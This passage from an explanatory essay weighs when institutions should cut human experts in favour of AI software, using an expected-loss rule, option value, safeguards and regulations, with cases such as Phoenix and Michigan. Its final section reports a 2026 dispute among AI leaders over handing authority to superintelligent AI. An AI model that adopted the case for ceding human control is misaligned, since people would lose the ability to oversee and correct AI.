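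When *p* is between 0.5 and 0.8, the cut is good for the office but bad overall. At *p* = 0.6, the office saves 10 million and expects to lose 40% of 20 million, or 8 million, for an expected net gain of 2 million. Claimants expect to lose 40% of 30 million, or 12 million. The combined expected loss is therefore 10 million, even though the managers may have estimated the odds correctly and acted in good faith.

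The smaller the institution's share of the loss, the less certain it needs to be that the software will work. If the office bore 10 million or less, it would gain by cutting no matter how unlikely the software was to work. Michigan's unemployment agency had an even worse incentive at first, because it collected penalties from the people its system wrongly accused. In 2022, almost nine years after the system went live, the Michigan Supreme Court exposed the state to more of the loss by allowing these people to sue it for damages.

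Phoenix shows how confident an institution may need to be when failure is expensive. The government expected to save about C$70 million a year. If even half of the C$5 billion spent on the payroll problems counts as loss, the rule would have required a 97% chance of success. Nobody could have known the size of the loss in advance, and defective software caused much of it. But an executive who thought failure might cost even C$700 million would have needed to be 90% sure of success.

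### Why waiting has a value of its own

The rule is a small example of what economists call option value. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue that a firm which can postpone an irreversible investment holds something like a financial option, a right to buy later without having to. Investing now uses up that option, so a project should earn enough to cover its ordinary costs plus the value of the lost option.

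This explains how an early cut can look profitable and still be a mistake. Suppose the software would save the office 10 million a year for ten years if it worked, and *p* is 0.7. Cutting now has a 70% chance of saving 100 million and a 30% chance of a net loss of 40 million, so it is worth 58 million on average. A manager who compares that only with keeping all the examiners permanently will cut. But waiting a year to see whether the software works has a 70% chance of saving 90 million and no chance of the loss, so it is worth 63 million on average.

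Waiting is most valuable when the decision is hard to reverse and the institution will soon learn something useful. Klarna could restore human customer service within months, so it had less reason to wait than Ford, which needed engineers with decades of experience. An institution that would learn nothing from a trial has no such reason to wait.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out the harm done by delay. If a year's wait would cost claimants 15 million because the present service is slow and often wrong, that sum should be added to *k*, and the required chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.5. An institution that ignores harm to outsiders can therefore wait too long as well as act too soon. The cost of the trial should also be added to *k*.

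Managers also have to guess *p*. In this example they should cut jobs if *p* is 0.85 and wait if it is 0.75, but few could justify choosing one figure over the other. Their main source of information may be a vendor, and their bonuses may depend on the savings. They can, however, cut only some of the jobs, since an office that is unsure about 100 jobs may have good evidence about 20 of them.

A one-year trial may be too short to reveal rare errors, or problems that appear only after staff lose the skills they learned without the software. The loss from a failure also depends on what other institutions do. A single office can hire examiners from its neighbours, but if fifty offices have cut their staff and rely on the same model, they will all be looking for the same people.

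A harder problem arises when the system succeeds. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) summarises an essay by the law professor Thomas A. Smith about machines whose advice is reliably better than a person's own. Following such advice is often rational in each case, but doing so over a career may erode the abilities on which human control depends. The rule would allow each of those decisions, because it counts a loss only if the system fails.

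### Safeguards and what they cost

The best-supported approach is to run a trial before making any cuts. The Swedish study, for instance, showed which mammogram readings a hospital could safely drop. A full trial costs up to a year of savings, but an office can start by testing the software on closed cases for much less. If experts check 150 randomly chosen decisions by the software and find no errors, the office can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. Closed cases don't show how the system handles missing documents or angry phone calls, so this test is better at ruling out a bad system than at approving a good one.

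Having people and the system do the same work in parallel fills much of that gap, though the institution has to pay for both. Canada rejected this approach for its Phoenix payroll system but is using it for the replacement, which has not yet issued any actual pay. The method suits payroll well because two correct calculations should agree to the cent. When an examiner and a program disagree about whether a claimant lied, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong, so a second examiner has to decide without knowing which answer came from the software.

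Booking savings only after the system delivers them is probably the cheapest safeguard, since the institution gives up only the chance to spend the money early. The evidence comes from a few cases rather than any controlled comparison, but Canada's is persuasive. Officials there had counted the savings in advance, and they argued that they could not afford to delay a system with known defects.

A reserve of practising experts costs more. Suppose the benefits office keeps 10 of its 100 examiners, at a cost of 1 million a year, and this halves the loss from a failure to 25 million. Cutting the rest now saves 9 million, and the chance of success needed to justify the cut falls from 0.8 to 0.64. A reserve can therefore make an otherwise reckless early cut reasonable. Michigan could recheck its fraud findings only because it still had staff who could decide cases. Reserve staff have to keep deciding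 real cases without the software to stay in practice.

Finally, an institution can write down in advance the conditions under which it will reverse course. Canada's pay department knew by July 2015 that its advisers were managing only about 150 files each, far below its forecast. A rule to stop further transfers if advisers averaged fewer than, say, 180 files would have applied immediately. Such a rule is easy to write, but following it can be expensive, so someone outside the project should have the power to enforce it. Vara's breast-screening software comes with such a rule, but the evidence that it works comes mainly from the company selling it. The plan also fails if the people needed to reverse course have left.

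### What the rules require

Governments require some of these safeguards, mainly for automated decisions about the public. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers federal AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them afterwards, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal, unless they grant a waiver. They had a year to comply or stop using the systems.

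Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess a system's likely impact before launch, test it and monitor its results. For decisions with the greatest impact, a person must make the final decision and the department must have a backup plan. Phoenix, a payroll calculator, came before the directive, so it doesn't show whether these rules work.

European Union data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's AI Act also requires testing and human oversight for high-risk systems. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them to as late as December 2027.

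Employment law requires less. Large American employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and New York State's notice form includes a question about whether automation, including AI, was a reason. EU employers have to consult workers' representatives. These rules give people time to prepare or object, but they don't require the employer to show that the AI can do the work.

None of these rules specifies when an institution may count the savings in its budget or how many practising experts it must keep. An agency could test its software, appoint a reviewer for each decision and still dismiss most of the people who can tell whether the reviewer is right. Enforcing the rules also takes staff, and the US tax agency lost most of its AI governance team.

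### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever make a much larger transfer of authority, by handing decisions to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than any human). *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems.

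According to Mills, they argue that if AI has been shown to outdo every human at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. They compare this with self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

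Other AI leaders rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects to what he calls a "silent consensus" that AI will inevitably displace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his argument that people who expect this have overestimated how quickly it would happen. Five or ten years ago, he said, they would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment than it has. He conceded that he could be wrong, for instance if AI-run companies start to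 outcompete human-run ones.

Amodei responded to Mills's report in Axios the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks that letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is often desirable and could save many lives. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

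On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more concrete proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, and say that OpenAI's September pause in training its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

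Anthropic took a smaller step alone that day. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

The two sides are closer than the argument made them sound. Both say that people should govern, and both sell AI that does more and more work by itself. The view Mills attributes to Anthropic employees applies to AI that has already shown it does better, so it does not justify premature deference, such as an executive dismissing experts today because superintelligence is coming.

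There is no settled answer to what should happen when a system has proved better at a decision that affects other people's rights. Smith argues that people deciding their own affairs may judge for themselves how much their own judgment matters, but that someone subject to an official's decision has a claim to an office that can answer for that decision. On that view, a patient could choose to rely on an AI's diagnosis, while a claimant accused of fraud could insist on a responsible official even if the software made fewer mistakes. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task does not resolve the fraud case, because deciding whether someone committed fraud involves both.
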